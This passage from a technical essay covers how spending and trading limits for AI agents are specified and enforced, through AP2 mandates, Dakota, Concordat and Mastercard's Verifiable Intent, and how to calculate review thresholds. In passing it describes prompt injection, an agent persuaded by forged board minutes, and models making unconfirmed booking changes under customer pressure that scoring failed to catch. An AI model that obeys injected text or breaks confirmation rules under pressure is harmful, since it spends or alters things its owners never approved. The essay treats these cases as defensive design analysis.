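Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74 per cent of the gross loss. Agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held about 11 per cent of positions but had 128 of the liquidations. Agents with the same strategy and a lower setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. This suggests that a lower rate limit would have prevented many of the losses, but users chose their own settings, and those who wanted the most trading may also have wanted more risk in other ways.

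Asking the agents to think about the danger didn't help. In 45 per cent of cases, the agent stated how far the price would have to move before liquidation, then chose the same position size anyway. Those positions ended in liquidation 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the others. Stating the risk probably didn't cause the liquidations, since agents with more aggressive plans were more likely to mention it.

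No published test seems to have compared similar agents under different position limits. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that designers often specify risk controls but few studies test them separately.

The closest thing to such a test concerns an automatic exit rule, which closes a position once it has lost 2 per cent or gained 4 per cent. The rule improved the result by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position compared with letting the agents decide when to sell. About 60 per cent of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The rule reduced losses, but none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried made the agents profitable. Results in real trading would probably have been worse, because the simulated accounts ignored some costs and liquidated positions later than the exchange would have.

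Limiting an agent's discretion may not reduce returns much either. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a system in which AI agents helped decide how much cash to hold with one that kept a constant share in cash, and estimated similar returns. The paper's simulated account gained 34.5 per cent between March and August 2026, against 14.4 per cent for a fund tracking the S&P 500, but it ran on fixed fallback rules, so the gain is weak evidence about language models' judgement.

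The automatic exit also had a fault similar to Knight Capital's. The software opened each position before placing the protective order, and a quota on such orders sometimes made the second step fail. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no protection. Barton and colleagues want to combine the two steps so that the agent can't open a position unless its exit is in place.

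## Specifications: how caps on agents are written and enforced

An agent may misread a spending limit in its prompt, so the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, puts the limit in a signed mandate. Software outside the agent checks the mandate before any money moves. Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, argues that without a common standard, each company will record customers' consent and limits in its own way.

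### Who signs and who checks

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant sells them, and its payment processor takes the money. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment details and releases them for an approved purchase. The trusted surface is the screen where the customer approves a mandate, and no language model may operate it.

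Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. A mandate is open while it contains only the customer's limits, and closed once it names a specific purchase. A customer who is present signs the closed mandates directly. If the agent is to buy something later by itself, the process has six steps:

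1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows them to the customer, who confirms with, say, a fingerprint. It then signs both with the customer's key.
3. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs it to confirm the contents and price.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider compares the payment with the limits the customer signed. If the payment passes, the provider releases a token that stands in for the card number.
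6. The merchant compares the order with the checkout mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. Both return signed receipts.

The open mandates also identify the agent's key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without that key.

In a simpler version, the company that supplies the agent signs for the customer after obtaining consent. AP2 requires the supplier to keep its signing key away from the agent, but nothing technical stops the supplier itself from signing a higher limit than the customer approved. A customer who also wants protection from the supplier's mistakes is better served by a mandate that a separate wallet or bank signs.

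AP2 lets one company play all five roles. When one does, the company that sells the goods also checks the limit. US brokers cannot rely on such an arrangement, because the Market Access Rule requires them to control their own checks.

### Why a program has to do the checking

AP2 requires every check to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input. No argument can change the result when such code compares 19,900 with 20,000, but a language model can be persuaded, as the journalists who forged board minutes for the newsroom shop found. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the customer's own agent.

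An experiment with airline customer-service agents supports this caution. The airline's rules required an explicit yes from the customer before any change to a booking. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) told simulated customers to push back the first time an agent asked for confirmation, with words such as "just do it and stop asking". When the rule was only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs and GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50. When a program, also called Concordat, withheld the booking-change tools until the customer's message contained a yes, neither model made an unconfirmed change.

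That zero is weak evidence because the program and the test used the same definition of a yes, so both would have counted "yes, but not that one" as a yes. The failure rate without the program is more informative, and so is the small change in task completion when it was added. Haiku completed 105 of 128 tasks with the program and 112 without it, while GPT-4.1 completed 22 of 50 with it and 20 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

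Haiku made no unconfirmed changes when the simulated customers were cooperative, so an owner could watch an agent for weeks without seeing it break a rule. Checking the results might not reveal violations either. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard scoring gave full marks to eight of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the final booking was correct.

### A $200 limit in practice

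AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a complete example, which together with its checkout mandate lets an agent buy a pair of limited-edition gold trainers:

| | What the customer allows | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to 20,000 cents ($200) | 19,900 cents ($199) |
| Seller | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant |
| Goods | One pair, women's size 9 | One pair, women's size 9 |
| Time | 3,600 seconds (one hour) | Agent signs after 13 seconds |

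The purchase meets every condition, so the credential provider can release the payment token. It would have to refuse a price of $201, a payment to another seller, a payment of €199 (the currency must match), or the same $199 purchase two hours later.

The mandate fixes the product and the maximum price, but it doesn't ensure that the price is fair. If the trainers normally cost $120 and the seller asks for $199, the payment passes. This matters because agents in the payment benchmark sometimes accepted inflated quotes. A customer who knows the usual price can set the maximum just above it, but that isn't possible for a customer who is using the agent to find out the price.

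Only the merchant checks the goods. To protect the customer's privacy, the credential provider receives a code that identifies the order but does not see what the order contains. If a dishonest merchant skipped the check and sent something else, the signed order would help the customer in a dispute, though AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others. But if the agent misunderstood the customer and still stayed within the mandate, the merchant could use the same records to show that the customer had signed limits allowing the purchase.

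For repeated purchases, a customer can add a recurrence constraint, which sets how often the agent may pay and, optionally, the maximum number of payments. The frequency can be "on demand" or range from daily to annually. AP2 allows a payment if the number of "current occurrences" doesn't exceed the maximum, but doesn't specify whether that number includes the new payment. With a maximum of 12, one company's software might therefore allow 12 payments and another's 13.

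A budget caps total spending under the mandate. Without one, the other limits can still allow a large total. Suppose a mandate allows payments of up to $200 on demand for an hour, with no budget and no maximum number of payments. An agent stuck in a loop at ten payments a minute could spend $120,000 before the mandate expired. A $1,000 budget would stop it after five $200 payments. The budget never resets, so an agent can't spend the full amount just before a reset and again just after, as it could with a daily limit. However, a customer who wants to allow $1,000 a month, spread over several purchases, has to sign a new mandate every month.

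AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest validity period that lets the agent finish its task. It also requires a verifier to reject any mandate containing a type of constraint the verifier doesn't recognise. But constraints are optional, so a customer could sign an open mandate with no maximum amount. FIA advises that trading systems reject orders when nobody has set a size limit, and the same rule would suit wallets. The trusted surface could refuse to sign a payment mandate that lacks a maximum.

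### Cents, dollars and a hundredfold error

AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example next to that definition has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which only make sense as dollars. The documentation still contained this example in late August 2026.

A developer who copies the example and writes 200.00 for a $200 limit may get a limit of $2, because some software treats 200.00 as the whole number 200, which is then read as cents. Someone will soon notice, because the agent can buy very little. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because probably nobody will notice it until the agent spends too much. If the mandate correctly gives the limit as 20000 cents and a verifier reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000.

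The trainers show how this could happen. The readable version of the merchant's order gives the price in dollars, as 199.0, while the payment mandate gives it in cents, as 19,900. A program that compared the price in the order directly with the limit of 20,000 cents would let through an order of up to $20,000.

The budget constraint is more ambiguous because its definition doesn't specify a unit. Its example is 1000.00, presumably dollars. If a developer who stores amounts in cents wrote a $1,000 budget as 100,000, a verifier that reads the number as dollars would allow $100,000. Software that always multiplies by 100 would also set limits in Japanese yen 100 times too high, because the yen has no smaller unit.

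Citigroup's trader made the same kind of mistake by typing an amount of money into a field for index units. A human reviewer of an AP2 mandate might catch a wrong unit if the confirmation screen displayed "$20,000". But in AP2's example signing request, for a $150 rabbit, the agent supplies the screen text ("USD 150.00") separately from the mandate's amount (15,000 cents). A faulty or hijacked agent could send 1,500,000 cents with the same text. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for showing the mandate's contents, so the surface should calculate the displayed price from the mandate and ignore the agent's text.

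A test would catch most of these errors before launch. The developer signs a $200 mandate, then checks that payments of $1.99 and $199 go through and that payments of $201 and $19,900 are rejected.

### Who keeps the running total

A verifier can check a maximum amount from a single payment, but to check a budget it also needs the amounts of all earlier payments. Under AP2's rule, the verifier adds the new amount to the amounts in all previously closed payment mandates and rejects the payment if the sum exceeds the budget. If an agent has signed payments totalling $850 against a $1,000 budget, the verifier would reject another payment of $200. Because the rule counts closed mandates, it covers purchases that the agent has authorised but the merchant hasn't yet charged. Some of Knight Capital's position limits left out the equivalent in trading, which is orders that the firm had sent but that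 were still outstanding.

However, the budget rule doesn't make anyone responsible for tracking the total. Suppose the customer lets the agent pay by card through one wallet or from a bank account through another. If each wallet counts only the payments it receives, the agent can spend $1,000 through each, or $2,000 in all. AP2 has an error message for a constraint that a verifier can't check, which can bring the customer back to approve the purchase in person. But a wallet may not detect that this message is needed, because AP2 lets the agent hide the other permitted payment methods to protect the customer's privacy.

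AP2 also tries to prevent double spending by forbidding the agent to reuse an open mandate after presenting it, unless the agent receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This rule is hard to reconcile with the recurrence constraint, whose purpose is to let an agent reuse a mandate after successful payments. It also places the duty on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. Wallets, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping payments, but they don't have to.

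Every payment under an open mandate needs a signature from the agent's key, whichever wallet handles it. AP2 suggests that ordinary code, which the language model can't bypass, could hold this key and check each closed mandate before signing. Because this code would sign every payment, it would be a good place to keep a running total of spending. But it usually belongs to the agent's supplier, so the owner would be relying on the supplier to count correctly.

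A customer can avoid the problem by allowing only one payment method, so that a single wallet handles every payment. Splitting the budget between the wallets also works, as in the SEC's example of a customer who trades in five markets. A third option is a shared record. The software supplier goodmeta points out that an individual service has access only to its own transactions, and offers a hosted service that checks each payment and places a hold on the budget. The shared record would have to be available whenever the agent tries to pay, and the wallets would have to refuse payments when the record is unavailable.

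### Counting payments that haven't happened yet

Dakota, a payments company whose customers can send stablecoins, keeps the running total itself and subtracts scheduled payments from the remaining budget it reports. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* describes an agent that has made three payments totalling $4,500 in July and scheduled another for $1,000. Dakota reports $14,500 remaining, which implies a monthly limit of $20,000. If it counted only completed payments, it would report $15,500, and an agent that spent all of that would leave nothing for the scheduled payment.

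This figure is a forecast and doesn't reserve any money. Suppose two payments of $10,000 enter the schedule at the same time. Each appears to fit within the $14,500, but together with the $4,500 already spent they would bring July's total to $24,500. Dakota enforces the limit only when a payment falls due, so it would send one and refuse the other. A supplier would go unpaid, and the owner might not find out until the due date.

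Cycles, a software project for controlling agents' spending, requires an agent to reserve part of the budget before it acts and report what it used afterwards. In the same situation, the first request would reserve $10,000, and the second would fail at once because only $4,500 remained. The owner could then postpone the payment or raise the limit in time. The system also needs a way to release reserved money when a purchase falls through, or abandoned reservations will gradually use up the budget.

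If a stored amount isn't a valid number, Dakota shows the remaining budget as a question mark and, sensibly, refuses payments until someone corrects the amount. Citigroup's order system, by contrast, carried on when a price was missing.

Owners can set Dakota's limits for all payees together or for each payee separately, and Dakota warns that confusing the two is the most common way to authorise too much. With three payees and a monthly limit of $10,000 on the total, the agent can spend $10,000 a month. With a limit of $10,000 per payee, it can spend $30,000, and adding a fourth payee raises that to $40,000 without anyone changing the limit. A limit per payee helps catch an inflated invoice, but the owner also needs a limit on the total.

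The limits count fees, so a $100 payment with a $10 fee uses $110 of the limit. They reset at the end of the day, week or month in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so for a customer one hour ahead, a payment at 00:25 on 1 August counts towards July. Dakota chose calendar months because a rolling 30-day period could block a bill due on the 15th of every month, since 15 February and 15 March are only 28 days apart in most years. As with any fixed reset, though, an agent can spend the full limit just before the reset and again just after it.

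### Changing a limit

Dakota requires dual authorization to change the limits themselves. An authorized signer other than the one the mandate applies to must approve the change, so a hijacked agent can't raise its own limit. A request to raise a limit from $10,000 to $100,000 is also easier to judge than the hundredth invoice of the week.

Raising a limit at Dakota doesn't erase past spending. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the owner raises it to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left. Owners used to raise a limit by canceling the mandate and creating a new one, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota doesn't let owners change a limit's period, because switching from monthly to daily would mean reinterpreting every earlier payment. If the owner changes the type of payee, Dakota requires the new version to include a limit across all payees.

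AP2 has the weakness that Dakota fixed, since each budget covers only the spending under one mandate. If a customer signs a second $1,000 mandate after the agent has spent $900 under the first, the agent can spend another $1,000, and may still have the $100 left on the first. An agent that repeatedly asks for new mandates could spend far more than the customer expects, even though the customer approved each one. The confirmation screen could help by showing how much the customer has already authorised that month.

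### Splitting a budget between agents

One agent may hand part of its work to another. A travel agent with a $500 budget might ask a second agent to book the hotel. If each has a $500 limit, they can spend $1,000 between them. The current version of AP2 does not cover this kind of delegation.

Concordat, the software from the airline experiment, avoids the problem by splitting the budget. If the first agent gives the second $200, Concordat subtracts that from the first agent's $500, leaving $300. The total stays at $500 however many times the agents divide it. If the first agent's budget is limited, the second's must be too. As with the SEC's five markets, splitting can leave money where it isn't needed. If the hotel costs $120, the second agent has $80 left over, while the first may not have enough.

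An early version had a serious fault. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could hand over −$200 and end up with more than it started with:

$500 − (−$200) = $700

The same version also let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi corrected both faults in version 0.0.4, which accepts only finite amounts of zero or more. The subtraction was correct, and a test that tried only sensible amounts would have passed. Tests of such a limit should also include negative amounts, zero, and amounts larger than the remaining budget.

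Concordat's dollar limit also works only if the developer's own program subtracts what the agent spends. The library automatically counts the text a model processes and the number of times it uses a tool, but it doesn't track spending in dollars. If the developer forgets this step, the budget stays at $500 while the agent spends real money, and the limit blocks nothing, much like Knight's unconnected limit of $2 million.

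Concordat can also reserve a decision for a person. For example, the agent may request a refund, but only the person can approve it. Another developer who extends the agent can't add a way to bypass the approval, because the software rejects the modified agent before it runs.

### Published rules and working controls

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), developed with Google, uses signed limits much like AP2's. The customer's device signs the limits, and the agent later signs the specific purchase. The payment details go to the card network and the order goes to the merchant. A card network is well placed to keep a running total, since it handles the payments made with a card at every merchant. That total wouldn't include what the agent spends from a bank account or with another network's card.

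In Mastercard's example, a customer asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software checks the amount and the seller when the agent buys. Details such as brand, colour and size are informational and are not checked, so a $290 racket of the wrong size could pass. The customer's authorisation lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, much longer than the hour in AP2's example. The longer period lets an agent wait for a price to fall, but it also gives a faulty agent more time to spend, so a cumulative limit matters more.

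The four designs place their controls in different hands:

| Design | Limits on money | Choice of payee | What a person approves | Who enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | Per payment and per mandate | List of merchants | Each purchase, or the limits in advance | Wallet, network and payment processor |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, draft | Amount range | Approved merchants and payees | Each purchase, or the limits in advance | Card network and merchant |
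| Dakota, beta | Per payment and per period, for each payee or in total | Payees named in the mandate | Every change to the limits | Dakota, when a payment falls due |
| Sikaroudi's Concordat | Total budget, split when agents delegate | Left to the developer | Steps the developer reserves for a person | The library and the developer's program |

Only Dakota's entry describes a payment company's own service, and that service is still in beta. AP2 and Verifiable Intent are specifications with sample code, and a wallet or card network has to adopt them before they protect anyone. Mastercard first published its specification and an initial implementation, and said that developer tools for Agent Pay, its own service for agents' purchases, would come later. If a wallet is advertised as supporting signed limits, its owner can test whether it enforces them by having the agent attempt a $201 purchase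 under a $200 mandate.

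## Calculating limits for an agent

A signed mandate can include any spending limit, but neither AP2 nor Mastercard's specification includes a method for choosing one. Economists have studied the similar problem of how much a company should let a manager spend before someone checks. Their models help explain why companies combine budgets with reviews of large items, but are based on a manager who wants to overspend. For an agent that makes honest mistakes, the owner can calculate limits from error rates, review costs and the loss they can bear.

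### A spending account plus audits

*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) models a company's headquarters and a division manager who comes across investment projects at random times. Only the manager knows how good each project is. She also enjoys running a bigger division, so she gets a private benefit from every dollar invested, though that benefit is worth less than a dollar. Headquarters can learn a project's quality by auditing it, at a fixed cost.

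In the best arrangement under these assumptions, headquarters gives the manager a spending account, tops it up over time and lets her pay for small projects from it without asking. She passes projects above a threshold to headquarters, which audits them and pays for the good ones with separate money. If an audit shows that she exaggerated, her account drops to zero.

Suppose the account holds $50,000 and the threshold is $20,000. A $15,000 project reduces the balance to $35,000. A $30,000 project would instead go to audit, even though the account could cover it, and the balance would stay at $50,000 if the project passed. In this model, it would be a mistake to wait until the account is empty before auditing anything.

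The account discourages waste because a manager who wastes $15,000 can't invest it later. An audit makes that penalty unnecessary, so headquarters doesn't deduct the cost of an audited project from the account. An audit costs the same for any project, while a large withdrawal could leave too little for good projects later, so above some project size an audit costs less than a withdrawal.

Malenko cites a survey of 115 firms in which 97 per cent required central approval for investments above a set size. Divisions still made about 40 per cent of capital spending without that approval. Such limits are evidently common, though the survey doesn't show whether firms set them at the right amounts.

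### What changes when the spender is software

Several of Malenko's assumptions fail for an agent whose errors are not self-interested:

| Malenko's assumption | An agent that makes honest mistakes | Consequence for its limits |
|---|---|---|
| The manager gains from every dollar spent | The agent gains nothing from a wrong payment | A shrinking balance caps the loss but doesn't make the agent careful |
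| The manager knows how good each project is | The agent doesn't know it has misread an order | The payment system must pick out large payments for review |
| An audit always finds the truth | Reviewers miss errors | The threshold depends on how many errors they catch |
| Headquarters can deter false claims by emptying the account | The threat doesn't prevent mistakes | Emptying the account only stops further payments |

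It still makes sense to base an agent's review threshold on payment size, because a review costs roughly the same for a $50 payment as for a $50,000 one, while the possible loss grows with the amount.

Malenko also considers a cheaper audit that sometimes finds nothing. Medium-sized projects then get the cheap audit and the largest get the thorough one. If the cheap audit is inconclusive, the manager may have to pay part of the cost from her account. This is a reason to count an agent's approved purchases towards its daily limit too, unless the reviewer is very reliable.

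In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) defend treating AI agents as self-interested. They argue that most providers are companies that want to maximise profit, and that their agents may acquire the same goal by design or through training. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in Claude Code's performance on complex tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and to setting the default effort level to medium. This seems to be better evidence about a company's choice of settings than about a model's motives.

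Their argument is stronger when the agent's supplier earns money from purchases. A supplier with a 3 per cent commission gains from every dollar the agent spends, much like Malenko's manager. A spending account can discourage the supplier from steering the agent towards wasteful purchases, because each one uses up money that could have earned the supplier commission later.

### Reviewing and capping totals

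*Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) applies a review threshold to a year's total spending instead of to single projects. A manager receives an annual budget and knows how much her department needs. She can waste the rest on things she enjoys, such as a $9,000 office chair. The organisation can audit her total at a cost and punish any misuse it finds.

In most cases the best rule is to audit only totals above a threshold. A manager who needs little will spend the most she can without an audit. If that is $60,000, also auditing some smaller totals won't change what she spends.

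The rule can change if unused money carries over to the next year. Suppose the budget is $100,000, and each year's needs are equally likely to be anything from zero to $150,000. If the manager values a wasted dollar at 10 cents and can carry over all unused money, Siemroth's formulas imply that she will spend at least $65,000 in the first year without audits. To reduce wasteful spending to $50,000, the organisation would audit totals between $50,000 and $80,000. It would leave higher totals alone because a manager who spends, say, $95,000 has given up valuable savings and so must have needed the money.

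That exception would be dangerous for a faulty agent, which doesn't value savings and could spend $95,000 by repeating one order. Its owner should keep reviewing the highest totals.

Capping a total also helps when the spender consistently wants a bit too much. In Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2011), a supervisor divides a fixed bonus pool of $150,000 among her employees. She may want to give everyone more than the company would, but with the total fixed, an extra dollar for one person means a dollar less for another. If her bias is the same for everyone, she divides the pool as the company would.

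Suppose an agent makes two purchases that should cost $100 and $200, but wants to spend $20 too much on each. Without a limit, it would spend $120 and $220. If its total spending is capped at $300, it has to cut $40. If it dislikes one large cut more than two small ones, it cuts $20 from each purchase and spends the right amounts. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, finds that such caps on the total come close to the ideal result when there are many independent decisions.

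A fixed total works poorly for a supervisor who favours extremes, and an agent that misplaces a decimal point is an extreme case because it could spend the whole $300 on one item. The owner therefore needs a limit on each transaction as well as a cap on the total.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents a loss only if the payment is wrong and the reviewer notices. It pays for itself when

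error probability × catch rate × amount > cost of the review

so the approval threshold is

threshold = cost of the review ÷ (error probability × catch rate)

Assume that a review costs $15 of someone's time and catches 70 per cent of wrong payments, and that the owner loses the full amount of any it misses. If 0.2 per cent of payments are wrong, the threshold is $15 ÷ (0.002 × 0.7), or about $10,700. If 2 per cent are wrong, it is about $1,070.

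A less attentive reviewer raises the thresholds. If the catch rate falls to 35 per cent, they double to about $21,400 and $2,140, because each review prevents half as much loss. They also double if the owner usually recovers half of a wrong payment. The cost of a review includes the cost of delay, so if holding up a payment costs another $10, the $10,700 threshold rises to about $17,900.

One agent may need several thresholds. If payments to familiar suppliers are wrong 0.2 per cent of the time and payments to new suppliers 2 per cent, the owner could review payments above $10,700 to familiar suppliers and above $1,070 to new ones. Each threshold should apply to the total going to one payee over several days, because an agent could otherwise stay below it by splitting a purchase.

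The error rate is the hardest input to find. The payment benchmark's rate of about 12 per cent would put the threshold near $170, but an agent dealing with ordinary suppliers should make fewer errors than one facing planted dishonest sellers.

An owner can estimate the error rate by checking an agent's early purchases. If a thorough check of n purchases finds no errors, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ n (with 95 per cent confidence, if errors are independent). After 100 clean purchases, the rate could still be 3 per cent, which gives a threshold of about $710. Lowering that upper limit to 0.2 per cent takes 1,500 clean purchases. The threshold can rise as the agent's record improves, much as EU rules let payment companies with less fraud skip identity checks on larger payments.

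At $15 each, 1,500 checks would cost $22,500, so many owners will have to use a rougher estimate. An agent's record on $120 purchases is also weak evidence of how it handles a $10,000 one.

The formula balances average costs and doesn't account for how badly one loss would hurt. At a 0.2 per cent error rate, an $8,000 payment goes through without review because the expected saving from review is only $11.20. An owner who would struggle to survive an $8,000 loss should review it anyway.

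### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of wrong payments will both miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, and more if they tend to miss the same ones:

joint miss rate = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

Here q is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same payments. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the amount by which the joint rate exceeds q², divided by q × (1 − q). If q is 10 per cent and ρ is 0.5, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent.

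| Correlation | Missed by both, per 1,000 wrong payments | Caught only by the second reviewer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Two approvers built on the same AI model, like the office shop's Claudius and Seymour Cash, probably belong in the lower rows. An owner who treats their approvals as independent would expect them both to miss 10 of every 1,000 wrong payments, but at a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss 55.

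Using another company's model as the approver may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, which favours mixing suppliers. But errors also overlap more between accurate models, which an owner would want as approvers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

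Even a different kind of AI judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and combining the two kinds helped little. Possible causes include shared training and unwritten conventions. If the instructions are the problem, replacing the model won't fix it, but giving the second approver a separate source, such as the original contract, might.

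These studies concern answers and grading, not payments, so the correlation of 0.5 used above is an assumption. An owner can measure the actual correlation by planting errors in test payments. If each approver misses 100 of 1,000 planted errors, and 55 of those are errors both missed, the correlation is 0.5.

A second reviewer is worth paying for only if the errors that they alone would catch cost more than the review. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent and a review cost of $15, an independent second reviewer pays off above about $83,000:

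$15 ÷ (0.002 × 0.09) ≈ $83,000

At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about $167,000. A first reviewer with the same 10 per cent miss rate is worth its cost for amounts above about $8,300.

An AI reviewer can be worthwhile despite a high correlation because it is cheap. If a second AI check costs 10 cents, it pays off for transactions above roughly $1,100 at a correlation of 0.5 and $5,600 at 0.9. But the owner shouldn't raise the agent's limits as if the second check were independent.

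### Limits for a purchasing agent

Suppose an agent normally makes 100 purchases a day averaging $120 each, for a daily total of $12,000. Suppose also that it can make at most two purchases a minute, that someone notices and stops a fault within 45 minutes, and that the owner can tolerate a $20,000 loss.

A fault can produce 90 payments in 45 minutes. If the transaction limit were the only control, it would have to be $20,000 ÷ 90, or about $222. With an average purchase of $120, that would probably block many ordinary orders. The result also depends heavily on how quickly someone reacts:

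| Time until someone stops the agent | Payments possible | Transaction limit needed without a cumulative limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 10 | $2,000 |
| 45 minutes | 90 | $222 |
| 8 hours | 960 | $21 |

A daily limit of $20,000 keeps the loss within the tolerable amount in all three cases, as long as the fault doesn't run past a reset. It also leaves $8,000 of room above normal spending. The owner should check the limit against the agent's busiest day too. If the agent has legitimately spent $26,000 on some days, the limit will block legitimate payments.

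Transaction size can then depend on the approval threshold. While the agent is new and the owner assumes a 2 per cent error rate, a person would have to approve purchases above $1,070. Reviewing all 100 purchases would cost $1,500 a day and prevent an expected loss of only $168. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent, it would prevent an expected loss of $17.

A fault that repeatedly makes $1,070 payments reaches the $20,000 daily limit in under ten minutes, and if it continues past the daily reset, it can spend $40,000. A spending account like Malenko's largely avoids this doubling. Suppose the account holds at most $20,000 and refills at $833 an hour, or about $20,000 a day. A 45-minute fault can then cost at most $20,625, whenever it starts. If nobody notices the fault for a full day, the loss can still reach $40,000.

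The maximum balance is essential because an agent that could keep everything it didn't spend would save $8,000 on a typical day and could have $100,000 available after ten days. Carrying money over may reward a thrifty manager, but it only increases the amount a faulty agent could lose.

An hourly limit can reduce the loss further. If the agent spreads its purchases over a ten-hour day, it spends about $1,200 an hour. A limit of $3,000 in any 60 minutes would cut the loss in a 45-minute fault to $3,000, and the daily limit would take effect only if the fault lasted more than about six and a half hours. The hourly limit is also better for an owner who can tolerate a loss of only $10,000, since a daily limit that low would stop the agent's normal work.

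### Ten agents with one owner

Ten such agents could lose $200,000 if they all failed together, which might happen if they run on the same model and receive the same faulty update. The shared limit they need depends on what they do.

If the ten agents divide up the original 100 purchases, a shared limit of $20,000 a day works as before. If each makes 100 purchases, their normal spending is $120,000 a day, and that limit would stop them within two hours. The owner could instead let the group spend at most $20,000 in any 60 minutes. This leaves room for normal spending of $12,000 an hour, and a fault that someone stops within 45 minutes can't cost more than $20,000.

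With only a shared limit, one faulty agent could use up the money and stop the other nine. If each agent also has an hourly limit of $3,000, one faulty agent leaves $17,000 for the others, which need about $10,800. The individual daily limits should stay too, in case nobody notices a fault for many hours.

The agents also have to divide the money the shared limit allows. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe experiments in which a model estimated how much each extra dollar would improve each part of a project, and an ordinary algorithm then divided the budget. This preserved more of the project's quality than letting a model divide the money directly, especially when the budget was tight. The experiments measured quality, not safety, and Talgam-Cohen helped run them. Still, having a model estimate and an algorithm allocate makes sense for spending limits, because an error in the model's estimates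 can misallocate the budget but can't increase it.

### Limits for a trading agent

Leaving aside the cost of closing a position, the earlier formula for trading losses gives a limit on the position's value:

notional limit = tolerable loss ÷ adverse price move

With a tolerable loss of $20,000 and an assumed adverse move of 10 per cent, the limit is $200,000. At 5 per cent it would be $400,000, and at 20 per cent $100,000. If closing the position costs another 1 per cent, the $200,000 limit falls to about $182,000.

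The 10 per cent figure is the weakest input. Citigroup and Knight Capital lost less than that on their mistaken trades, but one of Merrill Lynch's errors wiped out almost the whole price of a share. A $200,000 short position loses $200,000 if the price doubles. The owner should choose a separate percentage for each market and lower the limit when prices become more volatile. In the leverage experiments, hourly price moves were about six times as large in the most volatile markets as in the calmest, so the same loss limit would allow a position only about a sixth as large in the volatile ones.

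The limit should apply to the gross position, including open orders. If an agent has $200,000 of purchases and $200,000 of short sales, and the assets it bought fall 10 per cent while those it sold short rise 10 per cent, it loses $40,000, twice the tolerable amount.

A position limit doesn't stop an agent from losing money in fees by trading repeatedly. At the memecoin agents' rate of 2.3 per cent, five trades of $200,000 would cost $23,000. At 0.1 per cent, 100 trades of that size would cost $20,000. The owner also needs a limit on the total value traded each day, or a rule that stops new trades once the account has lost a set amount. Such a rule should still let the agent close its positions.

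### The cost of stopping halfway

A hard block can waste money by stopping work that is nearly finished. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that users of AI services complain of hitting usage limits and paying for incomplete answers. Similarly, if an agent buys a non-refundable $900 flight and the daily limit then blocks the hotel, the owner may have paid for a flight that can't be used.

An agent that has to reserve money before acting, as Cycles requires, can avoid this by reserving the cost of the whole trip at once. When it can't know the full cost in advance, the owner can set two limits. For example, the owner might stop the agent from starting new tasks once it has spent $16,000 in a day, but let the daily total reach $20,000 to finish tasks already under way. The payment system has to link each payment to its task, or the agent could present a new purchase as part of an old task.

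Whether to allow extra money depends on how the remaining cost compares with the value of the finished work. Suppose an agent has spent $400 on research that will be worth $450 when complete, and finishing it takes another $100. It makes sense to spend $100 to get $450 of value, even though the project as a whole will lose $50. But an agent stuck in a loop may always report that it needs only $100 more. Extensions should therefore require a person's approval, and the agent shouldn't get repeated extensions based only on its own estimates.

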